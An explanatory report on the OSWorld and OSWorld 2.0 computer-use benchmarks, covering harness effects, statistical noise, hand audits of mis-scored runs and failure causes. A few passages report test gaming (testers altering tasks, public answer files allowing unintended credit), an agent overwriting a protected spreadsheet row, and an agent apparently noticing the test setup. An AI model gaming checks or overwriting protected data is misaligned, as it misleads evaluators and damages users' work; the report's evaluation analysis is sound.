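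In July 2025, XLANG Lab described CoAct-1 as having reached 84.4% of human capability. That figure is CoAct-1's score of 60.76% divided by the students' 72%. CoAct-1 may have failed tasks that the students found trivial and completed others that they failed, so the ratio doesn't give the share of human work it could do. The same calculation would put Claude Fable 5 at 119% of human capability.

### One model, many scores

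The official entries for systems built around Claude Opus 4.5 show how much a score depends on everything around the model. All of these had a budget of 100 steps:

| System | Code | Attempts per task | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent S3 | Yes | 1 | 66.0% |
| UiPath Screen Agent | No | 1 | 67.1% |
| Agent S3, with help from GPT-5 | Yes | 10 | 72.6% |
| HIPPO Agent | Yes | 1 | 74.5% |
| VLAA-GUI | Yes | 1 | 76.3% |

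The developer's own figure for the model alone was 66.3%. Access to code can't explain the whole ten-point range, because Agent S3 had it and scored slightly lower than UiPath's agent, which didn't. Frameworks that use the same model and the same kinds of tools can still differ in how they plan, check their work and recover from errors.

Agent S3 makes ten attempts at each task, but only one is scored. *Surfer 2* explains that the system runs the attempts in parallel, briefly summarizes what the agent did and what changed in each, and picks the one that looks most successful. With GPT-5, this raised the score from 62.6% to 69.9%. The method is legitimate, but it needs about ten times as much computing and a separate machine for each attempt. It would also be awkward on real accounts, where it could send the same email ten times.

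Faults in the harness can affect scores as much as a new model does. While testing Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic fixed a bug in its zoom tool that appeared when the model sent several actions at once, and raised the limit on each turn from 16,000 tokens to 128,000. Anthropic then concluded that it had been underreporting the score of an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, which rose from 79.6% to 85.4% according to Steel.dev. That 5.8-point gain is more than three times the gap between Opus 4.8 and Mythos 5. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 72.1% in the official workbook and 78.5% on the revised harness. Anthropic made both changes together, so their separate effects are unknown.

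Step budgets can even reverse a ranking:

| Agent | 15 steps | 50 steps | 100 steps | 150 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoAct-1 | 39.8% | 56.4% | 59.9% | 60.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 42.9% | 58.1% | 62.9% | not given |

Sonnet 4.5 scored higher than CoAct-1 at every step limit tried with both agents. But CoAct-1's best score is higher than Sonnet's score with 50 steps, so comparing those two scores would rank the agents in the wrong order. The amount of work done in a step also varies. GBOX Agent scored 64.2% with 15 steps, more than CoAct-1 scored with 150. This may be because some harnesses let an agent do more in each turn, which Yutori's copy of the workbook doesn't record.

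The 2025 corrections raised scores by different amounts, so no fixed adjustment converts an old score into a new one. With 50 steps, UI-TARS-72B-DPO rose from 24.6% in earlier tests to 25.8% on OSWorld-Verified, and o3 paired with the GTA1-7B grounding model rose from 43.4% to 48.6%, though other details of the o3 setup may also have changed. The choice between 361 and 369 tasks matters less, and Anthropic states that it uses 361.

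Who runs the test also matters. R&D World (2026) lists OpenAI's figure of 78.7% for GPT-5.5, whereas Zhou and colleagues measured 72.3% when they ran 332 of the tasks in OSWorld's virtual machine. The different task sets and harnesses could explain the gap. But XLANG Lab says that some testers had altered tasks to get higher scores, which was one reason it began running agents itself. Even an official entry isn't always tested independently, because Xie and colleagues' published rules let trusted institutions submit their own recordings and monitoring data instead.

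### How much of a gap is noise

OSWorld's tasks are a small sample of everything people do on a desktop. If an agent scores $p$ on $n$ tasks, the usual 95% margin of error is

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}} = 1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.86 \times 0.14}{361}} \approx 0.036$$

for an agent with 86% on 361 tasks. The margin is 3.6 points either way, so the interval runs from 82.4% to 89.6%. It contains the official scores of Claude Opus 5 (83.4%), Pointer Agent with Opus 4.7 (83.6%) and Coasty CUA v1 (82.8%). The human baseline has a margin of about 4.6 points, so an agent at 72.6% hadn't measurably passed it.

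Intelligence Indeed's 90.2% is just outside the interval, but that score is uncertain too. If two agents attempted separate sets of 361 tasks and scored 90.2% and 86.0%, the margin of error on the difference would be about 4.7 points, which is more than the 4.2-point gap.

Both agents attempted essentially the same tasks, however, so a paired comparison can look only at tasks where one succeeded and the other failed. A gap of 4.2 points is about 15 tasks. If Intelligence Indeed's agent completed 25 tasks that Fable 5 failed, and failed 10 that Fable 5 completed, the standard error of the difference is $\sqrt{25 + 10} \approx 5.9$ tasks. The lead of 15 is then about 2.5 standard errors, which is unlikely to be chance. If the numbers were 40 and 25, the same lead would be only 1.9 standard errors, just short of the usual threshold. Either case is consistent with the total scores, but someone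 could count these tasks using the trajectories that the maintainers publish for verified runs.

An agent's score also varies between runs on the same tasks. Agent S3 with GPT-5 had a standard deviation of 1.5 points across ten single-attempt runs. With that much variation, two single runs of the same agent could easily differ by three or four points. Most official entries rest on one run, and the workbook lists their standard deviation as 0.0 only because there was no second run to compare. Averaging five runs, as Anthropic does, reduces this noise but can't remove the uncertainty that comes from having only 361 tasks.

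Fable 5's two scores, 85.0% in the developer's tests and 86.0% on the official leaderboard, are therefore as close as could be expected. The 0.4-point drop from Claude Mythos Preview (85.4%) to its successor, Mythos 5 (85.0%), is likewise no evidence that the newer model is worse at using a computer.

### Where other tests agree

Differences among leading models look much larger on some other benchmarks. In R&D World's table, Mythos 5 leads Opus 4.8 by 1.6 points on OSWorld-Verified but by 11.1 points on SWE-bench Pro, a test of software engineering. Mythos 5 also leads Mythos Preview by 2.5 points on SWE-bench Pro. OSWorld may now be too easy to separate these models, or they may really be closer in ability at operating a desktop than at programming.

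Results on Windows only partly support the OSWorld rankings. GPT-5 clearly led o3 on OSWorld-Verified, but that lead nearly disappeared on Windows Agent Arena. PC Agent-E scored almost twice as high on the original Windows Agent Arena as on OSWorld, so percentages on the two benchmarks aren't interchangeable, even though many of the tasks are shared.

*Windows Agent Arena* (2024) also tested people differently, having them do its tasks without help from the internet or other people. Tasks with more steps weren't necessarily harder for them. Spreadsheet and Windows utility tasks took the most steps but had the highest human success rates, while tasks in the video player VLC seemed hardest.

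Scoring intermediate steps can lower an agent's result. *OSWorld-Pro* (Dong, 2026) divides more than 300 tasks into over 2,800 subgoals, about nine per task, and uses AI judges to decide which ones the agent met. Claude Opus 5 scores 75.7% on it, compared with 83.4% on OSWorld. The lower score is surprising because an agent that finishes a task should normally have finished its parts. Some agents may reach the right result by a route the subgoals don't cover, or the tasks they fail may contain more subgoals than average.

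Benchmarks of office work can rank models in the same order as OSWorld but produce much lower scores. On AutomationBench, where agents carry out business workflows through software interfaces instead of a screen, Anthropic reports 17.4% for Fable 5 and 15.5% for Opus 4.8. The tasks include deliberate distractions and require agents to look up and follow company policies. A score of 86% on OSWorld therefore doesn't mean that an agent is ready to do that share of a person's job.

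### Letting users choose the tasks

In an arena, users supply the tasks instead of drawing on a fixed set. In *CoArena* (2026), a user submits an instruction, with files or a starting web page if needed, and two agents attempt it. The user then picks the better run without knowing which agent produced it. An entrant can be a single model or a team of agents, because users judge only what happens on the desktop and the delivered result. Computer Agent Arena (ICLR 2026) also has users compare agents on tasks the users choose, and XLANG Lab links to its scores from the OSWorld leaderboard.

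Users can notice damage or poor design that a script checking the final state misses, though they may overlook small errors. They also choose the tasks, so an agent's rating depends partly on who visits the arena.

Evaluators often turn such choices into Elo ratings, a system borrowed from chess. If one agent is rated $D$ points above another, its expected share of wins is

$$\frac{1}{1 + 10^{-D/400}}$$

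GDPval-AA tests models on professional work, gives them a command line and a web browser, and rates them through blind comparisons. In figures that Anthropic quotes, Fable 5 leads Opus 4.8 by about 42 points, which means it wins 56% of the time, and Opus 4.8 leads GPT-5.5 by about 121 points, which means it wins 67% of the time. The three models rank in the same order on OSWorld-Verified.

Arenas have sampling error too. To tell a 56% win rate from an even match with 95% confidence, evaluators need roughly 270 comparisons between the same two agents. If each comparison takes two desktop runs and a person's attention, ranking a dozen closely matched agents this way takes far more work than running OSWorld's 361 tasks once per agent.

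## What checks by hand found in OSWorld's tasks, verdicts and failed runs

An agent that scores 86% on OSWorld's usual 361 tasks fails about 50 of them. Each failure could come from the agent's own mistake, a changed website, an unclear instruction or a faulty script, and the score alone doesn't show which. Several teams have therefore checked the tasks and the recordings of runs by hand, sometimes using AI models for part of the reading.

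### Three hundred complaints

XLANG Lab began its 2025 repairs by collecting about 300 complaints from users, including some from OpenAI, Anthropic, ByteDance and Moonshot AI, which all develop their own agents. About ten people then spent roughly two months checking the complaints and repairing the tasks.

This method finds only the faults that someone notices and reports. Developers have good reason to complain when their agent unfairly fails a task, but none when it unfairly passes, so the list probably underrepresents scripts that are too lenient. XLANG Lab also says that most people who found a fault had no motivation to report it, and that testers ended up with their own versions of the environment.

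Apart from setup commands that ran too early, most of the faults fell into four groups:

| Fault | Example | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Changed website | A redesign moved the page elements that a script looked for | Check the page's address instead |
| CAPTCHA or other block | SeatGeek, a ticket site, kept out automated visitors | Use a similar site, Ticketek |
| Ambiguous wording | "Change the first two paragraphs to double line spacing", with an empty line between them | Accept either spacing for the empty line |
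| Strict script | A spreadsheet failed because of a "$" sign in a currency column | Ignore the sign |

A CAPTCHA is a puzzle that websites use to tell people from programs.

XLANG Lab changed scoring scripts rather than instructions wherever it could, so that new scores would stay comparable with old ones. If the instruction and starting files stay the same, the agent faces the same problem, and only the range of accepted results changes. Testers who kept an agent's final files could rescore an old run with the new script, but a new instruction requires a new run.

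When Speedtest.net removed the option to export results as a CSV file (a plain-text table), a new script wasn't enough, and the team had to change a task that relied on the option. The team also added restrictions such as "using only built-in features" where it was unclear whether a task was feasible. For example, an agent can download an image with a browser but not from within GIMP, so a vague request for an image is feasible only if the agent may leave GIMP.

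More tolerant scripts can also give credit for worse work. The team's script for comparing e-books used to multiply partial scores, and its replacement averages them. If a script compares three parts of a book and each matches the reference by 90%, multiplication gives $0.9^3 \approx 0.73$, while averaging gives 0.9, which is fairer. But if an agent gets two parts exactly right and leaves out the third, averaging raises its score from 0 to 0.67.

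### When websites change

In *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) measured how much changes to websites had damaged OSWorld. They wrote a checklist of common design faults, applied it to ten well-known benchmarks, and ran experiments to estimate the effect of the faults they found.

Website changes had broken 13 of the 46 Chrome tasks in the original OSWorld. Many of the tasks' scripts found a page element by its class, a label in the page's code, or by its XPath, which describes its place in the page's structure. If an XPath points to the second link in the third box and the site adds a box at the top, the script reads the wrong link.

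Zhu and colleagues estimate that these faults lowered UI-TARS's Chrome score by 28 percentage points. The 13 affected tasks make up 28% of the 46 Chrome tasks, so the estimate holds only if UI-TARS would have passed all 13 on working websites. That seems optimistic for an agent that completed about a quarter of OSWorld's tasks at the time, so 28 points is better read as an upper limit. Across all 369 tasks, these 13 can account for at most 3.5 points.

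To catch such faults early, the checklist recommends that a benchmark's developers write a program for each task that carries out a known correct solution, and run it regularly. If the program stops passing, either the website or the script has changed. XLANG Lab says it would monitor its tasks continuously if it started again. It also planned to replace some unstable sites with simulated ones, as *OSWORLD 2.0* later did on a larger scale.

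### Errors that remained after the repairs

Epoch AI reviewed OSWorld after the July 2025 repairs. One author examined all 361 tasks, and a second checked a random sample of the classifications. The published percentages reflect how often the two agreed.

They found serious errors in about 10% of the tasks, or roughly 36. Epoch AI considers this rate normal for an AI benchmark. The errors affect scores in different ways:

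- One task asks for a median price after the agent has filled the blanks with the average. The stored answer is 24.93, but Epoch AI calculated 25.27, so an agent that does the sum correctly fails.
- Another asks for rental cars at Boston's airport from the 10th to the 11th of the next month. The script also requires both times to be noon, which the instruction doesn't mention.
- In a third, the user wants to zoom out "a little bit" from a spreadsheet shown at 260%. The script accepts any lower figure, including 10%, at which nobody could read the cells.
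- A fourth refers to an "IMDB Top 30 list" that the reviewers couldn't identify.

If all 36 errors caused correct work to fail, a perfect agent would score about 90%. The highest official score in August 2026 was 90.2%, but agents may not have reached the limit, because some errors make tasks easier and the maintainers kept correcting tasks after the review.

Ambiguous instructions were harder to count. One task asks the agent to align text boxes on three slides to the right, centre and left. This could mean moving each box or aligning the text inside it, and some of the boxes belong to larger groups. One reviewer thought the task was too ambiguous to be fair, while the other guessed the intended meaning. The reviewers found that people who knew the conventions for slides, images or code were less likely to consider a task too unclear to attempt. An assistant needs to make sensible guesses,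 but an agent that operates LibreOffice perfectly can still guess wrong.

Epoch AI suggests that ambiguity affects at most 28% of the tasks, because people completed 72% of them. The true share could be higher, since people can guess what an unclear instruction means and pass. The 72% figure also comes from the 2024 tasks, before the repairs.

The review found that about 10% of tasks relied on live web data. A script for a TripAdvisor hotel search, for example, still used exact XPaths, so a change to the page could make the task impossible to pass.

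By Epoch AI's count, 15% of OSWorld's tasks, such as force-quitting a frozen program, need only a terminal. In a further 30%, scripts can replace much of the clicking. For example, a short Python program can fill every blank cell in a range with the value above it, once the agent knows which file is open. Removing an agent's code tool doesn't fully prevent it from using scripts. In one run, Claude Sonnet 4 had no such tool, but it installed two Python packages and used them to build a table of contacts.

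### Repairing tasks or leaving them alone

Epoch AI objects to OSWorld's continual updates. By its count, the July 2025 release changed most of the instructions, and later edits changed another 10%. If a repair makes ten impossible tasks possible, a capable agent can gain up to 2.8 points without improving. Someone who compares its score with an older agent's may then overestimate how much agents have improved.

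XLANG Lab says it mostly changed scripts, which is hard to reconcile with Epoch AI's count. Small clarifications, such as an exact filename, may explain part of the difference. XLANG Lab published a log of its repairs, so someone could count the edits that changed what the agent had to do.

The argument for repairing tasks is that they can break even when nobody edits them. Thirteen Chrome tasks broke while their files stayed the same, and without repairs, newer agents would have looked worse than they were. Repairs also make a benchmark more useful for training, because an agent that loses credit for correct work learns the wrong behavior.

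Epoch AI's objection is strongest for tasks that use only local files, since these stay the same until the maintainers change them. The case for repair is stronger for tasks that use live websites. The maintainers could address both concerns by releasing numbered versions and rerunning a few older agents on each one. XLANG Lab reran many agents in July 2025, which gave later results a common baseline, but a score without a version number is still hard to compare with others.

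### Correct work marked as failure

A fault in a task affects an agent's score only if the agent runs into it. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (Dong, Ma and colleagues, 2026) therefore examined a sample of 150 recorded runs that five benchmarks had marked as failures, including 57 from OSWorld-Verified.

Two AI models, GPT-5.5 and a version of Claude Sonnet, independently judged every run from its screenshots, actions and written reasoning. Two groups of people then reviewed 104 of the runs without seeing the models' answers. These were all 74 runs on which the models' answers differed about the verdict or the cause of failure, plus 30 on which they matched. The labels for the other 46 runs come from the models alone.

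| Finding | OSWorld | Four web benchmarks | All runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent failed | 47 | 75 | 122 |
| The script rejected correct work | 8 | 8 | 16 |
| The task or environment was broken | 2 | 5 | 7 |
| Unclear | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Total | 57 | 93 | 150 |

Scripts had wrongly marked 10.7% of the runs as failures, and another 4.7% came from broken tasks. For OSWorld alone, the figures were 14.0% and 3.5%. One OSWorld task required the battery percentage on a virtual machine that had no battery.

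These rates are rough, with a 95% interval of 10.4% to 22.0% for the two kinds of fault combined. The four judges' estimates of this combined rate ranged from 7.7% to 20.2% on the 104 runs they all reviewed. Those runs were deliberately chosen to include the hardest cases, but the range still shows that the result can depend considerably on who judges the runs.

GPT-5.5 and Claude found fewer wrongly failed runs when Dong and colleagues withheld the screenshots. GPT-5.5's count fell from 14 to 8, and Claude's fell from 10 to 6. Publishing only the agent's text and actions therefore makes a benchmark's mistakes harder to find.

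To see what such errors could do to a score, suppose that an agent scores $s$, that a share $f$ of its failures are wrong, and that a share $q$ of its passes are wrong. Its corrected score is

$$s + (1-s)f - sq$$

With $s = 0.80$, $f = 0.107$ and no wrong passes, this gives 0.821, so the agent's score rises by about two points. Using OSWorld's own rate of 14.0% for $f$ would raise it by nearly three. But Dong and colleagues sampled only failures, so they could not estimate $q$. At $f = 0.107$, the two kinds of error would cancel if 2.7% of the passes were wrong.

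For *Agentic Reward Modeling* (2026), Cui, Huang and colleagues ran Claude Sonnet 4.5 on all 361 OSWorld-Verified tasks and checked every pass by hand. Two researchers then each reviewed the failures separately, and the team overturned a verdict only if both considered it wrong.

The reviewers found no wrong passes among the roughly 202 tasks the agent passed (55.9%), so the true rate of wrong passes is probably below 1.5%. That is too low to cancel the wrong failures in the example above. However, the reviewers were checking whether the agent had completed the task, so they may have missed needless damage elsewhere on the machine. Passes by other agents need checking too, because OSWorld's answer files are public and some tasks give credit in unintended ways.

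Among the agent's failures, one researcher found 37 wrong verdicts and the other found 35, with 34 in common. Those 34 are about 21% of the failures, twice the rate in the five-benchmark audit. Correcting them would raise the agent's score from 55.9% to about 65%.

One task asked the agent to rename a photograph of Mount Hua after the mountain. The agent chose "Mount Huashan.jpg", but the script accepted only names such as "Mount Hua.jpg" and "Huashan Mountain.jpg". In another task, the agent switched Chrome to Korean with terminal commands, and the script didn't detect the change. A third verdict is more debatable, because the agent added a column in D to a table that filled columns A and B. The script checked only C, where most people would expect the new column.

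Cui and colleagues had an incentive to find mistakes like these, because they were developing an AI verifier as an alternative to scripts. Their verifier agreed with OSWorld's scripts on 83.1% of the runs and with the human verdicts on 92.9%. Requiring both researchers to agree makes the count of 34 more credible, but an independent team should repeat the check.

The nine-point correction probably doesn't apply to today's best agents. An agent that scores 90.2% fails only about 35 tasks, so it could gain nine points only if the scripts had wrongly failed it on nearly all of them. Newer agents may also give more of their answers in the form that the scripts expect, and the maintainers may have fixed some of the 34 tasks. Even so, the share of failures that are wrongly marked could well rise as agents improve. Weak agents usually fail before they produce anything that a strict script could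 wrongly reject. As agents get better, they make fewer of these early mistakes, and a very strong agent may have few failures left apart from the wrongly marked ones.

### From missed clicks to ignored feedback

In 2024, OSWorld's creators also examined 550 failed runs, collected under different input settings, and found inaccurate mouse clicks in more than 75% of them. Comments in the agents' code often described the right step even when the click landed in the wrong place. A missed click could open an unrelated program or a pop-up that the agent couldn't close.

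Dong and colleagues classified the 122 genuine failures in their audit by the earliest mistake that made the run fail:

| Cause | Runs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Ignoring feedback, stopping too soon or checking badly | 48 | 39.3% |
| Planning or misreading the task | 43 | 35.2% |
| Carrying out the step, including grounding | 17 | 13.9% |
| Other or unclear | 14 | 11.5% |

Only nine of the 122 failures, or 7.4%, began with a grounding error. The largest group was 36 runs in which the agent kept repeating an action that had no effect. In a web task, one agent clicked "ALL RESULTS" 27 times while the page continued to show "No Results".

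The fall from 75% to 7% exaggerates the improvement in clicking. The 2024 figure covers any run that contained an inaccurate click, while the 2026 figure covers only runs in which a grounding error was the decisive first mistake. If an agent misses a button and clicks the same empty spot 20 times, the 2024 method records a click error, but the 2026 method may record a failure to notice feedback. Also, most of the 122 runs came from web benchmarks, where targets are often larger than on a desktop.

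The two AI models agreed much less about causes than about verdicts. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.71 for verdicts and 0.41 for causes. Because agreement on causes was lower and only five runs separate planning from verification in the table, the order of those two is uncertain. The gap between them and grounding is much larger, so a second review is more likely to find it again.

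### Following an agent step by step

Zhilin Wang and colleagues at NVIDIA built OSWorld-Pro, a set of 305 new tasks that can show more precisely where an agent gets stuck. One AI model wrote the tasks and another divided them into 2,814 subgoals, which people then inspected and corrected. Most subgoals depend on earlier ones. In one task, the agent has to create a spreadsheet before it can add a chart and copy that chart into a presentation.

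The team recruited 25 annotators and reviewers, who spent more than 5,000 hours labelling recorded runs. For each step, they noted which subgoal the agent was working on, whether that subgoal was feasible, and whether the step advanced or completed it. A reviewer first labelled the same run independently, then compared the results with the annotator's. The team used these labels to choose an AI judge, GPT-5.6 Sol, which then scored 14 models. The judge matched 94.1% of the human verdicts on whether the agent had completed a subgoal, compared with 95.6% for the independent reviewers.

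Claude Opus 5's 75.7% on OSWorld-Pro is consistent with its 83.4% on OSWorld because OSWorld-Pro uses different tasks rather than dividing OSWorld's into parts. OSWorld-Pro's tasks involve an average of 3.45 applications, compared with 1.34 in OSWorld. A task is scored as complete only if the agent completes every feasible subgoal, so a single mistake by the judge can cause a whole task to be marked as failed.

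Opus 5 completes 85.6% of the feasible subgoals. A typical task has about nine, so if its failures were independent, it would complete only about a quarter of tasks. It completes three quarters because its failures are concentrated in a few tasks, where one early failure can block all the later subgoals. GPT-5.6 Sol completes more subgoals (93.1%) but slightly fewer whole tasks (74.8%), so which model looks better depends on whether partial work is useful.

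The step labels also allow a comparison by type of action. The middle columns below give the share of each model's actions that made progress towards a feasible subgoal:

| Model | Clicks | Drags and pointer moves | Keyboard | Whole tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 89.0% | 73.9% | 92.9% | 75.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 86.3% | 41.0% | 89.2% | 76.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 86.9% | 66.5% | 73.7% | 74.8% |
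| Qwen 3.8 Flash Next | 72.4% | 53.9% | 76.6% | 55.1% |
| MiniMax M3 | 39.0% | 24.2% | 78.2% | 28.9% |

These figures measure grounding only indirectly, because an accurate click on the wrong menu also makes no progress. The 11% of Opus 5's clicks that achieved nothing therefore weren't all misses. Zhilin Wang and colleagues looked at individual runs and found that Claude and GPT-5.6 rarely missed a basic target. MiniMax M3 often did, for example when trying to close a window, so clicking is still a serious obstacle for some models released in 2026.

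Opus 4.7 was much worse than Opus 5 at dragging but completed about as many tasks. Dragging and moving the pointer are uncommon in these tasks, so an agent can be bad at them without losing many points. A benchmark of image editing or slide design might rank the two models differently.

MiniMax M3 scores 75.2% on OSWorld, 46 points above its OSWorld-Pro score. It does worst on tasks that use Linux versions and desktop designs not found in OSWorld, scoring 10.1% where Opus 5 scores 74.7%. The paper suggests that these systems are rare in training data, which would mean that part of MiniMax M3's OSWorld score comes from training on similar Ubuntu desktops.

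The labels also show waste in successful runs. In one, Opus 5 completed every subgoal but at one point spent 59 steps on actions unrelated to its goal. Opus 5 spends an average of 9.5 steps on an impossible subgoal before abandoning it, while Claude Sonnet 5 spends 39.8, which would use up most of a 50-step budget.

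## Hours-long workflows and the OSWorld 2.0 benchmark

XLANG Lab designed OSWorld 2.0, its June 2026 benchmark, to test agents on work that takes hours instead of minutes. It has 108 tasks, and the median one would take a skilled person an estimated 1.6 hours. Claude Opus 4.7, taking one action per turn, needed 318 steps on average.

The human times are rough estimates. For every task, two annotators each chose a range, such as 10–30 minutes or 2–5 hours, and *OSWORLD 2.0* takes the geometric mean of the two midpoints. If one annotator chose 1–2 hours and the other 2–5, the midpoints are 90 and 210 minutes and the estimate is $\sqrt{90 \times 210} \approx 137$ minutes. The paper gives no human success rate to compare with the students' 72% on OSWorld.

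Trained annotators wrote about 90% of the tasks after learning the software from tutorials and documentation. XLANG Lab also interviewed professionals, which produced good ideas but took too long to scale. When the team asked an AI model for ideas, its suggestions tended to combine unrelated operations. Most of the tasks therefore reflect a careful outsider's understanding of professional work, and may miss conventions that an accountant or engineer would take for granted.

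About 65% of the tasks need at least two applications or websites. Besides OSWorld's office programs, agents may have to use FreeCAD for engineering design, Shotcut for video editing, or the resettable copies of email and banking sites. Each task has a consistent user profile, so a hotel charge in the bank account matches a receipt in the inbox. Otherwise an agent couldn't tell a deliberate discrepancy from a mistake by the task's author.

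### Checkpoints and the AI judge

Tasks have an average of about 27 checkpoints. The scoring software applies them to the final state in any order. Epoch AI reports the binary score, which is the share of tasks in which every checkpoint passes. The partial score is the average credit per task, so an agent can have a high one without completing any task.

Scripts do most of the checking. Claude Sonnet 4.6 answers yes-or-no questions that are hard to script, such as whether an edited image meets the requirements. Its answers account for 11.53% of the total score and at most half of the score for any one task. On a test set from 20 tasks, it agreed with people on 98.5% of checkpoints.

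An error rate that low hardly affects the partial score, but it affects the binary score more because one checkpoint wrongly marked as failed fails the whole task. If the judge decides three of a task's checkpoints and its errors are independent, it gets at least one wrong about 4% of the time.

### One expense claim from start to finish

In one task, the user has attended a conference in San Diego and given a talk at Stanford, and wants the agent to claim the costs. The agent has to follow a policy document, find receipts in the user's email, compare them with bank charges and fill in a form on an expenses site. It can take the user's personal details from an earlier claim. *OSWORLD 2.0* follows one run of 493 steps:

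| Step | What the agent did | Why it mattered later |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | Read the account codes in the policy, such as 10120 for conference airfare | Each line of the claim needs the right code |
| 97–102 | Opened two Airbnb receipts | The claim needs their dates, amounts and images |
| 139 | Found the employee number and cost centre in an old claim | The new claim's first page asks for them |
| 249 | Filtered the bank account by travel and found four charges | The policy requires a check against bank records |
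| 274 | Ran a Python script that put the evidence into three documents | The claim needs attachments |
| 290 | Filled in the first page of the claim | The choice of template determines the available expense types |
| 492 | Submitted the claim | |

No single step is difficult for a person. One Airbnb receipt lists four nights at $461.50 each, a service fee of $260.61 and taxes of $247.38, and the agent has to use the total of $2,353.99. But the agent reads the account codes nearly 300 steps before it reaches the form, and by then it has looked through dozens of other screens.

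A new email may also change the information during the run, so the agent has to reconsider amounts it has already settled on. The evidence contains an inconsistency that the agent should ask the user about before submitting.

The agent in this run earned 0.76. It submitted the claim but made mistakes in the location for the daily allowance and did not attach some of the images. An accounts department might send such a claim back, and the run counts as a failure under binary scoring.

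### Users who answer and messages that interrupt

Six tasks test whether an agent knows when to ask a question. A simulated user, also played by Claude Sonnet 4.6, answers from a limited set of facts. In one task, a student needs a form for a US visa and has to show $18,000 in funds, but the bank certificate shows only $12,000. One agent completed nine questionnaires, noticed the shortfall and asked for a new certificate before submitting. Weaker agents submitted the incomplete application.

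The same agent then questioned the replacement certificate because the file had a random name, was in a hidden folder and shared several details with the original. The paper praises this caution, but the name and folder may be by-products of how the simulator delivers files, so the agent may have noticed the test setup rather than a suspicious document.

In ten tasks, new information arrives while the agent is working. XLANG Lab calls this a dynamic environment. In one task, the agent acts as an accountant's assistant and has to fill in a purchase-order form using rules that a manager has posted in a team chat. During the run, the manager makes an exception for a camera, then raises the limit on hardware from $1,000 to $2,000 and changes the approved supplier. A $1,500 order that the agent rejected earlier might now be acceptable, but only from the new supplier. The agent therefore has to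 recheck finished rows and apply the new rules to the rest.

Claude Opus 4.7 kept the spreadsheet in order but missed a late approval for a colleague. GPT-5.5 edited the file's underlying code and overwrote a protected row. Even so, each model completed three of the ten dynamic tasks, a higher rate than on the benchmark as a whole. This result doesn't suggest that interruptions are unusually hard, but ten tasks are too few to conclude that they are easy.

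### The first results

XLANG Lab gave every model up to 500 steps. "Batched" means that the model could send several actions in one turn. The last column divides the cost per task by the binary score:

| Model | Binary | Partial | Cost per task | Cost per completed task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8, batched | 20.6% | 54.8% | $72.40 | $351 |
| Claude Opus 4.7, batched | 18.2% | 48.9% | $33.60 | $185 |
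| GPT-5.5, batched | 13.0% | 49.5% | $25.50 | $196 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 8.3% | 41.5% | $22.30 | $269 |
| MiniMax M3 | 4.6% | 22.3% | $2.40 | $52 |

Running the benchmark once with Opus 4.8 costs about $7,800, or $72.40 per task. A person paid $45 an hour would cost about the same if each task took 1.6 hours. MiniMax M3 has a low cost per completed task, but someone would have to check about 22 attempts to find each completed one.

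Opus 4.8 leads GPT-5.5 mainly because it completed more tasks. Completed tasks contribute 20.6 points to Opus 4.8's partial score of 54.8%, so it earned an average of 43% on the tasks it didn't complete. The same calculation gives 42% for GPT-5.5.

Raising the step limit helped only some agents. Snorkel AI, a data company that helped develop the benchmark, keeps an *OSWORLD 2.0* leaderboard with results for three step limits. GPT-5.5 completed 13.0% of the tasks whether the limit was 150, 300 or 500 steps. Opus 4.7, taking one action per turn, rose from 4.6% at 150 steps to 13.0% at 300 and 13.9% at 500.

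Success rates fell as tasks got longer. On tasks estimated to take a human under 45 minutes, GPT-5.5 completed 24% and Opus 4.7 completed 20%. Those two models, Sonnet 4.6 and MiniMax M3 completed none of the 17 tasks estimated at 163 minutes or more. This comparison doesn't include Opus 4.8. An agent with a true success rate of 13% would fail all 17 tasks about 9% of the time by chance, so a zero from one model would be weak evidence that its true rate is lower. Zeros from all four models are stronger evidence, though the models may share weaknesses.

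Task length doesn't fully explain the agents' low scores. *OSWORLD 2.0* reports that, among tasks that should take a person less than half an hour, the agents' average score was below 30% on 44% of tasks and above 70% on only 11%. For example, an agent can fail to close a moving pop-up, which takes a person a moment.

### Scores up to December 2026

The official leaderboard had not changed since 25 June when Yutori's *OSWorld 2.0 Leaderboard* last checked it in September. Later scores come from Snorkel AI and from developers, many of them through Steel.dev's list of late November:

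| System | Binary | Partial | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 41.7% | 77.9% | Developer's test, with modified tasks and grading |
| Claude Opus 5 | 44.3% | 77.7% | Snorkel AI's higher entry |
| Simular's Sai | 28.3% | 73.0% | Developer's test, $15.70 per task |
| GPT-6 Astra | not given | 72.6% | Developer's test, offline tasks only |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 39.3% | 69.6% | Snorkel AI's leaderboard |
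| Gemini 4 Argon | not given | 69.2% | Developer's test, offline tasks only, best of three runs |
| Claude Opus 5 | 31.4% | 68.3% | Snorkel AI's lower entry |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 27.3% | 62.7% | Snorkel AI's leaderboard |

Simular reported 73% for Sai in the summer, and OpenAI reported 62.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Both are partial scores. Sai has a higher partial score than Opus 5's lower entry but completes fewer tasks. Steel.dev's list has no entry for Claude Fable 5.2 or GPT-6.2 Astra.

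Snorkel AI doesn't explain why Opus 5 has two entries with the same settings. The higher score, 44.33%, can't come from a single run on all 108 tasks, because 47 completed tasks would give 43.52% and 48 would give 44.44%. It matches 43 out of 97, so some tasks may be missing. Counting 11 missing tasks as failures would lower the score to 39.8%, still well above the other entry.

XLANG Lab anticipated part of this problem by dating each release of the benchmark and never editing old ones. This addresses Epoch AI's main objection to OSWorld's continual updates. But developers now use two releases and different graders, and sometimes run only the tasks that work without the internet, so their scores are still hard to compare.

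Even Opus 5's lower entry is about 11 points above Opus 4.8's binary score, so the improvement is too large to dismiss. Agents have also become faster. OpenAI estimates that GPT-6 Astra spends about 40 minutes on a task, compared with about 75 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Both are faster than the median person, but the human time measures how long it takes to finish the task, and most of the agents' attempts probably still leave part of it undone.

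### Why long runs fail

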